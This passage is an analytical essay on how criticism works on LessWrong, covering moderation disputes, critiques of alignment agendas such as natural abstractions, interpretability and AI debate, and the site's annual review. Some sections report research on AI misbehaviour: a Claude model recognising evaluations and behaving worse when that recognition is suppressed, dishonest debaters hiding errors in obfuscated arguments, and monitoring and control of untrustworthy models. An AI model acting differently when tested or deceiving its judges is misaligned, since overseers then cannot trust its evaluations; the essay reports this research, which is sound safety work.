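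Commenters on *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong* had mixed reactions to the finished system. One user thought it was a great general method and expected few problems, because LessWrong's voters were mostly gentle and accurate. Others complained that the site had no fixed laws and that moderators could do as they liked. The moderators have answered that effort alone doesn't earn a place on the site, and that they spend a lot of time explaining to people where they stand. One moderator prefers limits to bans because a limited user can still complain and reply to comments on their own posts.

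These arguments are hard to settle without knowing how many good objections the limits have prevented. But the system clearly measures popularity, so it can separate confused comments from correct but unwelcome ones only if the voters can.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

The most disputed moderation decision of recent years was the three-year ban of a critic, Said Achmiz, which Oliver Habryka announced on 22 August 2025 in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Achmiz had been on the site since 2010 and, by an earlier count, had about 13,500 karma. Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to get Achmiz to become a good commenter "by my lights", and that he was now giving up.

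Part of the case for the ban is that a critic can do harm without breaking a rule in any single comment. If authors expect a draining argument each time they post, some will post less, and the site loses what they would have written. Readers who like the critic's comments don't bear that burden. Habryka also considered whether people could ignore Achmiz and whether the site needed some kind of justice process, but still decided on the ban.

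Some users suspected that the real cause was Achmiz's long quarrel with one prominent author. Habryka denied this, saying that none of the main examples in his post came from that quarrel and that even an earlier ruling on it had mostly concerned Achmiz's general conduct on the site.

Achmiz objected that saying he had failed to learn how to comment well assumed there was something to learn. He wrote that he and the moderators disagreed about what the rules should be. This is a strong objection to the language of Habryka's post, but a weaker one to the ban itself, because somebody has to run the site, and two people who disagree about its rules for seven years can't both get the rules they want.

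Said Achmiz's defenders thought LessWrong was losing something rare by banning him. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* valued him as a check against self-deception: "If I can’t explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don’t understand it." It also argued that the ban contradicted LessWrong's stated values. In *Of course it’s by his lights. How else could it be?*, a moderator replied that screening people, correcting them and changing the site's design were all part of the job, but also wanted to find out whether the critics were right.

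On 2 September, Sting (2025) challenged the decision in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?* and tried to raise the factual question of how many authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka said that by default he would move the post into the comments of the original announcement, because he didn't want the dispute to keep returning in new posts. He said people could argue with that policy, and promised not to move a complaint about it. A critic replied that the usual guidelines didn't justify hiding the post, and that Habryka could have linked to his earlier answers instead.

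Habryka had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, so he had a reason to want it closed. But the post he moved was one that criticised him, and moving it made it harder to find. Academic journals have the same problem when editors handle complaints about themselves.

### Text written by AI

RobertM also complained that a language model had written much of Anthropic's blog post, which he thought might explain some of the exaggerations. But he used AI writing himself when he asked Claude to refute the paper's argument that systems which reliably optimise for a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems. Claude's rebuttal was that systems which produce grammatical English are just as rare, and that training is a directed search. The author agreed, and said the paper's point was that every such property takes hard work.

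RobertM had labelled the passage as Claude's, roughly in line with LessWrong's policy on AI-written text. The policy allowed such text, but as a rough guide, writers who used AI were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, enough to read the text several times and edit it heavily. A 1,000-word objection would therefore take at least 20 minutes. They were not to include anything they hadn't checked or didn't understand, or to write in the usual style of an AI assistant. They could put longer AI passages in a collapsible section.

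The policy asks people to spend time on their comments, but readers can't tell from a comment how long its writer spent on it. Style is easier to judge, so a careful newcomer who writes like a chatbot may fare worse than a careless one who doesn't. Still, the moderators have a real problem. One wrote that screening new users had become much more demanding now that language models were sending people to LessWrong.

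### Whether outsiders get a hearing

The critics in these two threads got answers, and some of the exchanges led the authors to change what they had written. It helped that the comments were specific. Johnston named particular models and tasks, and the person who knew about the follow-up experiment brought its data, so a reader could check both comments without knowing who had written them.

A comment thread shows only the objections that make it through several barriers, so good ones can be missing. A newcomer has to get past the moderators, has no karma to offset a few downvotes, and needs an existing member to promote their comment to the Alignment Forum.

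The moderators can fairly reply that most of what they stop would have wasted everyone's time, and that without some filter the researchers would leave. Both sides are guessing about comments that the public can't read. One user said their complaint about the rate limits came late because they were rate limited each time they thought of writing it.

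## Posts that criticise a whole research agenda

Posts that criticise a whole research agenda usually mix objections to details with doubts about whether the agenda is worth pursuing. Researchers who accept such a critique have to rethink work they may have spent years on, whereas a comment thread can lead to a smaller change, such as a new heading or a revised abstract.

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised about a dozen agendas at once in 2022 and spared only a few. Two that he treated fairly kindly, natural abstractions and interpretability, received long critiques of their own in 2023. In 2020, a researcher who had helped invent AI debate co-wrote a critique of it.

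### Soares on plans that miss the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares judged current research by whether it would help with a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system's abilities will eventually work far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its good behaviour won't carry over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

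Soares thinks nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at any chosen goal through such a change, even a simple goal like turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Engineers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects that it would do something else after the change. He then considered a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He thinks this proposal assumes a solution to an even harder version of the diamond problem, because truth is much harder to define than a lattice of carbon atoms.

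He had a different objection to work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which researchers try to train a second system to report what an AI model knows. He argued that much of the model's new ability might not come from training, just as people keep most of their technical knowledge in their culture and not in their genes. The reporting system would then face concepts unlike any it had seen. If it were capable enough to keep up, it would go through its own sharp left turn, and people would need a reason to trust it.

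He counted nine or more approaches that either assumed the key problem away or tried to avoid it, and about two more that offered small safety gains at best. He considered about three approaches that MIRI supported to be real attempts on part of the problem, along with natural abstractions and perhaps interpretability, if its researchers aimed high enough. He didn't think a real attempt had to be likely to work. He rejected the main hypothesis behind natural abstractions, but wrote that a hundred largely unrelated long shots of that kind might put the odds in humanity's favour.

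It looks bad that Soares judged his own employer, MIRI, so favourably. He explained that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks meets the standard.

Most of the post consists of dialogues between Soares and imaginary versions of other researchers. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting them, and said that checking with everyone would have delayed the post too much. One commenter would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, because readers can't check a stereotype in the critic's head the way they can check a quotation. Soares did quote Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who work on how an AI should extend human values to unfamiliar situations, at their request. Armstrong replied that Soares had still seized on a minor part of their method, having the AI ask people about ambiguous cases, which Armstrong had repeatedly tried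 to play down.

Others also disputed Soares's descriptions of their work. The truthful AI paper has an appendix on alignment, whose main author said that truthfulness was never meant as a plan for the central problems and quoted a passage there about expecting to run into many of the same difficulties. Soares had portrayed John Wentworth, the researcher behind natural abstractions, as neglecting that work for a study of human values. Wentworth said he had never spent much time on the study.

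Rohin Shah agreed that his plans did little about a sharp left turn, but said he thought one unlikely and was working on the futures he did expect. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. The criticism has little force against either of them unless Soares can first persuade them that the turn is coming, and he wasn't trying to give the full argument for that in this post.

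Paul Christiano gave the longest answer. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had proposed the ELK problem, and he thought Soares's objection was too vague to help anyone working on it. The Center's researchers write down particular ways in which an AI might gain abilities outside training, then check whether a proposed solution would still work. Christiano listed four:

- The AI might search internally for strategies that work well.
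- Patterns of thought that gain influence might spread inside it, much as genes spread in a population.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might create new algorithms that carry new risks.

He thought some of these problems were real but none were fatal. For instance, he argued that an aligned AI that discovers a risky new way of thinking is in the same position as future humans who discover one, and will also want to avoid the danger. He asked for a specific kind of computation on which ELK would fail.

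Wentworth sided with Soares. He suspected Christiano of assuming that people could already state the problem concretely, when finding a faithful statement of it might be the hardest part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that a critic should be able to give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, not that the critic had to state it formally. He compared himself to a cryptographer who is defending against one known type of attack while a sceptic tells him that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth replied, "I basically buy it".

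Another commenter criticised the comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it didn't directly train their goals. People's values come from learning during their lives, so the commenter thought human learning was a much better guide to how training shapes an AI's values. If that is right, the birth control example is weak evidence for a sharp left turn.

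Nothing since 2022 has settled the argument. Soares had written that his view doesn't predict much more advance evidence than people already had, so several years of mostly well-behaved models don't count for or against it.

### The telephone theorem and natural abstractions

Wentworth hypothesises that most minds, including AI systems, settle on roughly the same summaries of the world. If they do, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and direct the system towards them. He proposed that these natural summaries consist of information that many parts of a thing share. For example, a person watching a gear turn may notice how fast it spins and ignore the motion of its atoms. Any small patch of the gear reveals its speed, but almost nothing about a particular atom on the far side.

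Wentworth had spread these ideas over many informal posts, and readers could easily confuse what he had proved with what he suspected. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and wrote out formal proofs of two theorems before criticising it. They also met Wentworth to check their understanding and showed him a draft.

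One of the results is the telephone theorem, which recalls the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Take a chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Then there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that

P(X₀ | Xₙ) = P(X₀ | fₙ(Xₙ)) for every n,

and fₙ(Xₙ) converges in probability to some random variable as n grows.

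Here fₙ(Xₙ) is a summary of the nth variable that keeps all the information it contains about X₀, the start of the chain. That information can't increase from one step to the next or fall below zero, so the losses must eventually approach zero and the summary stabilises.

Wentworth claimed that, in most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. He wrote that, if his proofs held up, this was now "basically proven". But the theorem places no limit on the size of the summary. In a game of telephone where every player repeats the message perfectly, the final summary can be as long as the original message, and the theorem still holds. Chan and colleagues agreed that our universe has good small summaries, but they thought people should believe this because of examples and intuition rather than the theorem.

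They also pointed out that the theorem describes what happens at an infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter only at short range. The gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in the noise at the distance of another galaxy. They added that two summaries could contain the same information in codes too different to translate between. An AI could then share our abstractions and still be unreadable to us.

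The definitions also depend on how the system is described. Suppose two particles are either both at position 1 or both at position −1. Knowing one position is enough to know the other, so the particles share information. They can also be described by their midpoint, which is 1 or −1, and the distance between them, which is always 0. These two quantities share no information, although the particles haven't changed. Physicists use both kinds of description.

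Chan and colleagues also reported that Wentworth had told them in conversation that a proof he mentioned in his 2022 update was wrong. The proof was meant to link natural abstractions to a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions, and he now put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. Anyone who had relied on the update had no obvious way to know that.

They worried that more than three years of work had produced no major experiments, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly a claim about the real world. He had left some mathematical details for a mathematician to clean up later, and none did so for about a year and a half, until this critique.

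Wentworth answered point by point in the comments. He agreed with the points about codes and infinite distances, and said he had been working on both. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven.

Wentworth resisted the point about descriptions. Physical influence travels locally, so he thought the universe has a strongly preferred division into neighbouring regions, and that a description mixing distant regions was unnatural. One of the critics doubted this, because describing a large group of particles by their centre of mass is reasonable even though it mixes distant particles. A physicist who studies redundant information in quantum mechanics then reported that several researchers in that field also use locality to choose their variables. This makes Wentworth's answer look less ad hoc, though it doesn't show that his theory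 works.

Wentworth and the critic disagreed most about rigour. Wentworth argued that academics have incentives to make their work defensible, and that adding the wrong formal details early wastes time. The critic accepted part of this but saw a danger in thinking about important problems for years without producing results that anyone can use. Wentworth later conceded more on finite distances, which had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of the original posts: "Perhaps your instincts here are better than mine!"

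Soares reviewed Wentworth's work the same month, found the technical ideas oversold, and thought Chan and colleagues had written the better review.

The agenda has continued on a small scale. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it. The papers it lists include *Natural Latents*, in which Wentworth and David Lorell prove theorems that allow for approximation errors, and a paper on levels of abstraction that Lang, one of the critics, later co-wrote. Wentworth was already working on approximation when the critique appeared, so that change can't be credited entirely to the critics.

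### Ségerie's case against interpretability

Neel Nanda had compiled a long list of ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie (2023) argued against nearly all of them. He warned that he had preferred overly strong claims to carefully hedged ones, so that readers would start arguing about specific points. Nanda was among those who gave him feedback.

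One theory on the list was that interpretability would help people predict future systems. Ségerie answered that researchers mostly used it to explain behaviour after the fact, and that it had shown little predictive power. He also doubted that it would let auditors catch a deceptive model. He thought researchers should choose the best method for each goal separately, and that interpretability often wouldn't be the best. He gave more weight to conceptual advances, which he doubted interpretability would help with. He also worried that successful interpretability research could make AI systems more capable as well as safer.

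Ngo replied "Strong disagree". He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it applies to almost any unproven field, so a funder can't use it to decide how much interpretability research to fund.

A critic also complained that Ségerie had listed alternatives without arguing for them. Ségerie thought the list was valuable in itself because it named neglected agendas. But his case depended on comparing interpretability with those alternatives, and someone who thought little of them had no reason to leave interpretability for them.

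A later post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, grants that Ségerie gave three valid general reasons for doubt and then tries to answer them. It also argues that to reject a whole field, he had to show that it wouldn't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. A defender can therefore start from reasonable assumptions about current models without ruling out every exception.

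The best evidence came from interpretability teams themselves. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team tested whether the concepts these tools pick out helped detect users with harmful intentions, including in prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes, simple classifiers fitted directly to a model's internal activity, did better and needed few resources. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

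Later in 2025 the team went further. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that it would now measure progress on tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested was one of the examples that had influenced him. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse, so its ordinary test results had made it look safer than it was.

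Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful sooner. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. The company already used these translations to build monitors for its working systems, though the team didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

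Some of Ségerie's arguments have held up better than others. DeepMind's finding that simple linear probes beat a more ambitious method at a practical task fits his advice to compare methods goal by goal. Both teams also moved away from the deep understanding he doubted would arrive. But linear probes also use a model's internals, so their success gives little reason to ignore them. Researchers have now used internal evidence to audit a model, and Anthropic uses it in monitoring, which goes against his pessimism about both.

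There is no good evidence that his post caused either change. Nanda had given feedback on it in 2023, and his team kept working on sparse autoencoders well after that. When the team did cut back, it cited its own experiments and other recent work on them.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and other academic researchers describe a related and growing concern that interpretability research has had little practical effect. They think the field mostly needs better standards for judging results, and suggest asking whether a finding helps someone outside interpretability make a decision. This is close to Nanda's position, and it lets researchers keep methods that meet this standard.

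The pragmatic approach now has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that comparing it with less demanding methods that never look inside a model will favour work that wins the comparison over work that improves understanding. It also questions tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, because people can't trace a description back to the activity that produced it, and the tools may describe thoughts the model never had. If so, the method Lindsey's team found most promising could mislead its users.

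### Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to judge AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so an honest debater would usually win. They supported this with a mathematical result showing that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge can settle a much larger class of problems than the judge could check alone.

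In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the debaters. They found several tricks that dishonest debaters could use, and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning only after hearing the reply. To prevent this, they let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater, made before the reply showed which meaning would be convenient. None of their changes stopped a dishonest debater from making a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

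Suppose two AI systems debate whether a 600-digit number N is prime. N is the product of two large primes, but the judge knows only how to divide one number by another. The dishonest system claims that N is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 1 and √N, which is at most 10³⁰⁰. The system splits the numbers in that interval into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of N. All but one of these claims are true.

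The honest system can use a standard test to establish that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. As long as numbers of this size are too hard to factor, the system can't tell which range contains the false claim and has to guess. It has a 999 in 1,000 chance of challenging a true claim and losing. Even if the honest system guesses correctly, the dishonest one can divide that range into another 1,000 parts, and so on for about 100 rounds, until they reach a single number that the judge can test.

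The honest debater can correctly say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument that a number is prime, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. The 2018 result didn't rule out this problem because a perfect debater would find the divisor, whereas real debaters have limited computing power.

A calculation that is short for an AI may be far too long for a person to follow, so debaters need to break it into simpler pieces. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, they can then examine only one path through the pieces, but natural ways of doing this run into the obfuscated arguments problem.

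Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix for the problem, which they thought might also seriously limit iterated distillation and amplification. In this related proposal by Christiano, people use AI helpers to break hard questions into easier ones, then train new models on the results. Barnes discussed the connection in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, while she was working at OpenAI. The post also became reading for a course on alignment, and TYPE III AUDIO published a recording of it for the course.

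Their critique is unusual because the people with most reason to defend debate contributed to it. Christiano had co-written the original proposal, and Geoffrey Irving, its lead author, commented on the draft. Five years later, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras wrote *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which gives a partial solution.

In the new protocol, one system, the prover, still breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, now only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and marks its probability as too low or too high, and the debate continues on that claim.

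In a simplified version of the game, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. The prover can't find the divisor either, so suppose it picks a range at random and says "higher". It gains 0.001 with probability 0.999 and loses 0.999 with probability 0.001:

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

The estimator doesn't need to locate an error that the prover can't locate either, because on average the prover gains nothing by hiding it.

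The protocol assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when its probabilities are slightly wrong. The argument about primes isn't stable, because raising 1,000 probabilities from 99.9% to 100% changes its conclusion from "not prime" to "prime". Without a stable argument, an honest prover can't be sure of winning, so the protocol may fail to establish some true claims. How often important questions have stable arguments is still an open problem.

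One forum commenter didn't think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Another replied that most people who knew about the problem should change their view significantly, unless they had already realised that it threatened only the ability to prove true claims. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She also wanted to test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, because studies that aim only to beat a baseline need many examples and so tend to use shallow ones.

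### Which critiques gave others something to use

| Critique | Target | Could readers check the main claim? | Response | What others could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | About a dozen agendas | Mostly not | Several researchers rejected the premise or his description of their work | Christiano's list of ways an AI might gain abilities, written in reply |
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | One researcher's agenda | Yes, for the theory | Wentworth conceded several points | Formal proofs and a list of gaps |
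| Ségerie, 2023 | A whole field | In part | Ngo rejected the reasoning, and a later post answered it at length | Arguments to test, but no clear result |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | A method one of them had helped to invent | Yes | Irving co-wrote a partial solution | A precise problem for later protocols to solve |

The more useful of the four critiques seem to be the ones that made checkable claims. All four named their targets and drew responses from people with a stake in the work, so those features can't explain the difference. A reader could see that the telephone theorem includes nothing about the size of the summary, and a researcher could try to design a debate in which the obfuscated argument fails. Soares gave his readers nothing comparable to check, and the most reusable part of that discussion came from Christiano, who was trying to make Soares's objection specific enough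 to answer.

The two checkable critiques also came from people who knew the work unusually well. Chan and colleagues had spoken to Wentworth, and Christiano had helped to design debate. The critiques may have succeeded because of this knowledge, with the precision of their claims only a result of it. Four cases are too few to tell whether knowledge or precision mattered. People also still discuss all four years later, so the sample leaves out critiques that everyone ignored.

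A checkable critique can also fail to convey what its writers care about most. One writer of the natural abstractions critique stood by every gap they had found, but doubted that the post had been especially useful or influential. The writer had wanted newcomers to see that Wentworth was far more optimistic about the agenda than its progress justified, and regretted not making that clear enough. Next time, the writer would focus on a few main points and worry less about covering everything.

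## The annual review: judging posts a year later

In the winter of 2024–25, LessWrong users voted on the best posts of 2023. They considered two critiques from that year, Chan and colleagues' on natural abstractions and Ségerie's on interpretability. The site has run this review every winter since 2019 and calls it "kind of like our site's peer review process". But the voters judge work that has already been public for a year or two, so a bad result can't prevent publication.

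Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, wrote in *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019) that he had heard many complaints that scientific peer review is thankless work, varies dramatically in quality and gets mixed up with politics. He wasn't sure whether the public or a few trusted thinkers should do the judging, so the first review combined the two. He was most confident that the review should deal with older posts.

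Reviewers writing a year later have evidence that the first commenters didn't. LessWrong suggests that they ask whether a post still affects their thinking and whether later work has invalidated it. One reviewer on the Alignment Forum wrote that a post's core thesis was wrong, and that many people had since drawn confident, mistaken conclusions from it.

The delay also has a drawback. One user argued that an author needs this kind of evaluation early, before the idea has grown into a series of posts and while it is still easy to drop. By that standard, a review that starts many months later is far too late.

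### From 4,826 posts to 50

The review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025 and had three phases. In the first, which lasted about two weeks, users nominated posts by casting preliminary votes for them. A post needed positive votes from at least two people to advance.

The second phase is a month of discussion. Anyone, including the post's author, can write a review, a special kind of comment that evaluates the post. The organisers want specifics. They would rather hear that someone sent a post to seven people and it helped them understand a particular idea than that the post is great or overrated.

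Posts with at least one review go on to the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. Voters have to at least skim the reviews on the voting page before they settle on a vote. The LessWrong team treats the result as a strong guide to which posts belong in its collection for the year, but reserves the right to make its own editorial choices.

These rules were the same as the year before, although the team says it may change the process dramatically at any time. Every review so far has begun between 21 November and 5 December. LessWrong doesn't appear to have published rules for the review of 2025 posts by 5 December 2026, so it isn't yet clear what will differ.

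The number of posts considered grew from about 1,500 in the first review to 4,250 in the review of 2021 posts. The figures below come from the results announcements: Ben Pace's *2018 Review* (2020), Raemon's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) and RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). RobertM, who wrote the rebuttal of the "hot mess" paper, is on the LessWrong team.

| | Posts of 2018 | Posts of 2023 | Posts of 2024 |
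|---|---|---|---|
| Posts considered | About 1,500 | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 75 (at least twice) | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | Not given | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 100 | 94 |
| Voters | 59 | 408 | 363 |

About one 2024 post in seven received a nomination, and one in 25 ended with both a review and a positive total. The number of reviewers has more than doubled since the first year, but the number of posts has more than tripled.

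In the first review, 39 people wrote 120 reviews. When 82 of these had been written, 24 were by authors discussing their own posts. There is no published total number of reviews for 2024, but 196 posts had at least one review each, so the 94 reviewers must have averaged at least two. A serious review takes time. Someone who reviewed a paper involving linear probes spent about eight hours on it, half of them rereading the paper and refreshing their memory of earlier work.

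### What 500 points will buy

Each voter has a budget of 500 points and can vote for a post at a strength of 1, 4 or 9, which cost 1, 10 and 45 points. The prices fit the formula

cost of strength n = n(n + 1)/2,

so the first unit of strength costs one point, the second costs two, and the ninth costs nine. The organisers call this quadratic voting. One reader objected that the prices aren't quadratic, presumably because they aren't the squares 1, 16 and 81, but n²/2 + n/2 is a quadratic function too.

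If a voter gives a 9 to six posts, a 4 to fifteen and a 1 to eighty, these votes use 270, 150 and 80 points, which is the whole budget. Raising one more post from 4 to 9 would take another 35 points. The same 35 points could raise three posts from 1 to 4 and give eight others a first vote, so the voter would have to care a lot about the one post to raise it instead.

The nth unit of strength in a vote takes n points. Suppose each unit of strength on a post is worth v to the voter, and a point used elsewhere is worth λ. The voter should add the nth unit only if v is at least λn, so the best strength is roughly v/λ. A post that matters twice as much to the voter gets about twice the strength, though the ballot rounds this to 1, 4 or 9. If every unit took one point and votes had no upper limit, a voter who wanted the most influence would put all 500 points on a single favourite.

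This works only when voters run short of points, and most don't. One user complained that 500 points was far too many, because only very active readers could use them all and everyone else would have less influence. Of the 363 people who voted on 2024 posts, only 135 cast six or more votes. The other 228 cast at most five, which can't use more than 225 points, so they could give a 9 to everything they liked without having to choose between posts. If a voter exceeds 500 points, the system scales down all their votes in proportion.

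The team then multiplies each vote by the weight of the user's strong vote, which depends on karma. Raemon estimated that most long-term users have a weight of 8 or 9, and that a few reach 14. A vote of 9 counts as 126 from a user with a weight of 14, but as 9 from a new user with a weight of 1. Under the earlier system, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else's, and Raemon disliked the arbitrary cutoff. The published results show votes before multiplication so that nobody can identify a voter from the size of their vote.

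Weighting votes by karma may matter less than it seems. In the first review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. When the team opened the vote to others the next year, it compared the results with and without the new voters and found no major differences in the top ten or the top 40 to 50. The team also hid authors' names and shuffled the posts during the first review, but later stopped doing so to make the lists easier to use. One organiser pointed out that readers see who wrote a post as soon as they open it.

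### How far the results differ from karma

The three 2024 posts with the most karma were an appeal for donations to LessWrong, an album of songs, and a collection of OpenAI emails from a court case. None of them appears to have received a review, so they couldn't reach the final vote. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, came first in the review and had six posts in the top 50, but he wrote none of the five posts with the most karma. The organisers don't seem to have compared the karma and review rankings in full, so these cases show only that the two can differ sharply at the top.

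Both 2023 critiques did well. Chan and colleagues' critique came 14th, three places above *Natural Latents: The Math*, a post from the agenda it criticised. Voters evidently rated the critique more highly than one of its own writers did. Ségerie's critique came 26th.

Each voter has a single vote to cover everything they think of a post, so a high ranking doesn't mean that voters found it correct. One 2024 post argued that a field's typical researchers, not its best ones, decide which ideas spread. One reviewer thought this was false and voted against the post. Another gave it a 4 because the subject was important, and would have given it a 9 if it had been argued better. When the team introduced a new display for the winners in 2024, named "The LeastWrong", a commenter on *New LessWrong review winner UI* called both that name and the older "Best of LessWrong" exaggerations, and suggested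 "LessWrong Review Winners". The suggested name is the most accurate of the three, since a post can win partly on votes from people who think its argument is weak.

The single ranking also makes posts on unrelated subjects compete. Another user thought AI posts might fill the top places because AI had become the site's main topic, which would discourage people from writing about anything else. The user also thought people who come to LessWrong only for AI might be tempted to vote against all the other posts. If votes against a post use as many points as votes for it, a reader could vote −1 on a hundred posts with 100 points, slightly more than two votes of 9 use. The user proposed two separate lists of 25.

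### What a critical review can do

The organisers wanted criticism from the start. In *Please Critique Things for the Review!* (2020), Raemon wrote that he had spent a lot of time defending authors' right to share unfinished ideas, but that the review was for "pruning, not babbling". The team offered $2,000 in prizes to reviewers, the same amount it offered for the top posts.

Raemon also wanted rewritten posts and follow-up work to be a key part of the review process, as he wrote in *Reviews as "How should this be improved to meet the bar?"* (2020). One post that was rewritten was by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who had used a mathematical model to argue that agents with many different goals will tend to seek power. One reviewer called the post excellent but wrote mostly about its faults and how to fix them. Turner published a rewrite for the annual review in December 2020. By his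 account, he had spent several hundred hours since December 2019 generalising the theorems and making the paper more rigorous, so the annual review gave him an occasion to present the improvements but can't have caused most of them.

The thresholds create a problem for critics. A weak post drops out if nobody reviews it, but a critical review qualifies it for the final vote and moves it up the list that voters see. A user who pointed this out said a critic could wait for someone else to write a positive review first, but would have to keep checking. The user suggested letting people mark their reviews as critical, so that these wouldn't count towards the threshold.

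An organiser raised a related problem in reply. A new review also brings the post to the front page, where people who like it may see it and vote for it. This hurts a critic who wants to bring down a popular post, but not one explaining why a post that readers already doubt isn't good. The organiser wasn't sure the problem needed solving.

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the same threshold for its own review. *Decade Review update* justifies it by arguing that people should reconsider posts in today's context instead of relying on the karma the posts originally received. The user's suggestion would serve that purpose well, since at least one person would have to say that a post still had value. But people occasionally nominate a post because they think it was bad and want others to look back at it. The organisers like such nominations, and under the suggested rule these posts might never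 reach the vote.

Raemon thought the biggest problem with past reviews was that people had little reason to write careful ones, because readers who found a post years later wouldn't necessarily see the critique. Prizes had been a temporary fix. Since the review of 2023 posts, LessWrong has shown any review with at least 10 karma next to the post in its display of winners. Raemon advises critics to put their main argument in the first sentence, because people skimming the page may read nothing else.

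The top post of 2023 was about AI control, which means getting safe work from untrustworthy models. John Wentworth reviewed it with an essay called *The Case Against AI Control Research*, and visitors who skim the list of winners now see his objection beside the post. Raemon didn't fully agree with Wentworth, but said no other review that year had changed his view of the world so directly.

A critic still needs 10 karma from many of the same readers who voted for the post, although one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma is enough. Unpopular reviews can also have an effect. RobertM named Zack Davis as the reviewer voters disagreed with most in the review of 2024 posts. RobertM disagreed with Davis less than the voters did, and at least one of Davis's reviews influenced his votes, which he said few reviews did.

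### The proposal for an "anti-review"

The display helps only with posts that win. If a popular post turns out to be false, voters may rank it low or ignore it, and it then disappears from the review with no notice that it was wrong. RobertM introduced the review of 2024 posts by asking whether LessWrong was "full of bullshit". He argued that the site needed some way to check ideas it had once been enthusiastic about, because most of its subjects don't allow decisive experiments. Even in machine learning, where experiments are fairly easy to repeat, he thought it was unclear how much people could learn from them about the risk from AI.

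A commenter replied that the review was the wrong tool for this. They compared it to the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment in which people test a rule by turning over cards, and most choose cards that could confirm the rule but overlook one that could refute it. The review similarly involves searching for good posts but not bad ones. The commenter proposed an "anti-review" to identify posts that were widely loved but false or hopelessly confused, though they admitted it would create worse social dynamics.

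Someone who was apparently an organiser replied that the review already does a fairly good job of showing which popular posts didn't hold up. Anyone who wants a list can take the posts with the most karma and remove those that did well in the review. Nobody will thoroughly review a post that was obviously a fad, but the commenter thought this does no harm if everyone knows it was a fad.

For 2024, that list would start with the appeal for donations, the album and the emails. Readers had good reasons to like all three, and nobody neglected them because they were false. The subtraction can't distinguish a refuted post from one that was never meant to last, and it doesn't show why a post is on the list. It also fails when regulars know that an idea is discredited and newcomers don't. The anti-review would produce a public explanation of what went wrong, but it would also embarrass authors, and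 the team already worries about driving them away.

### A separate review for alignment research

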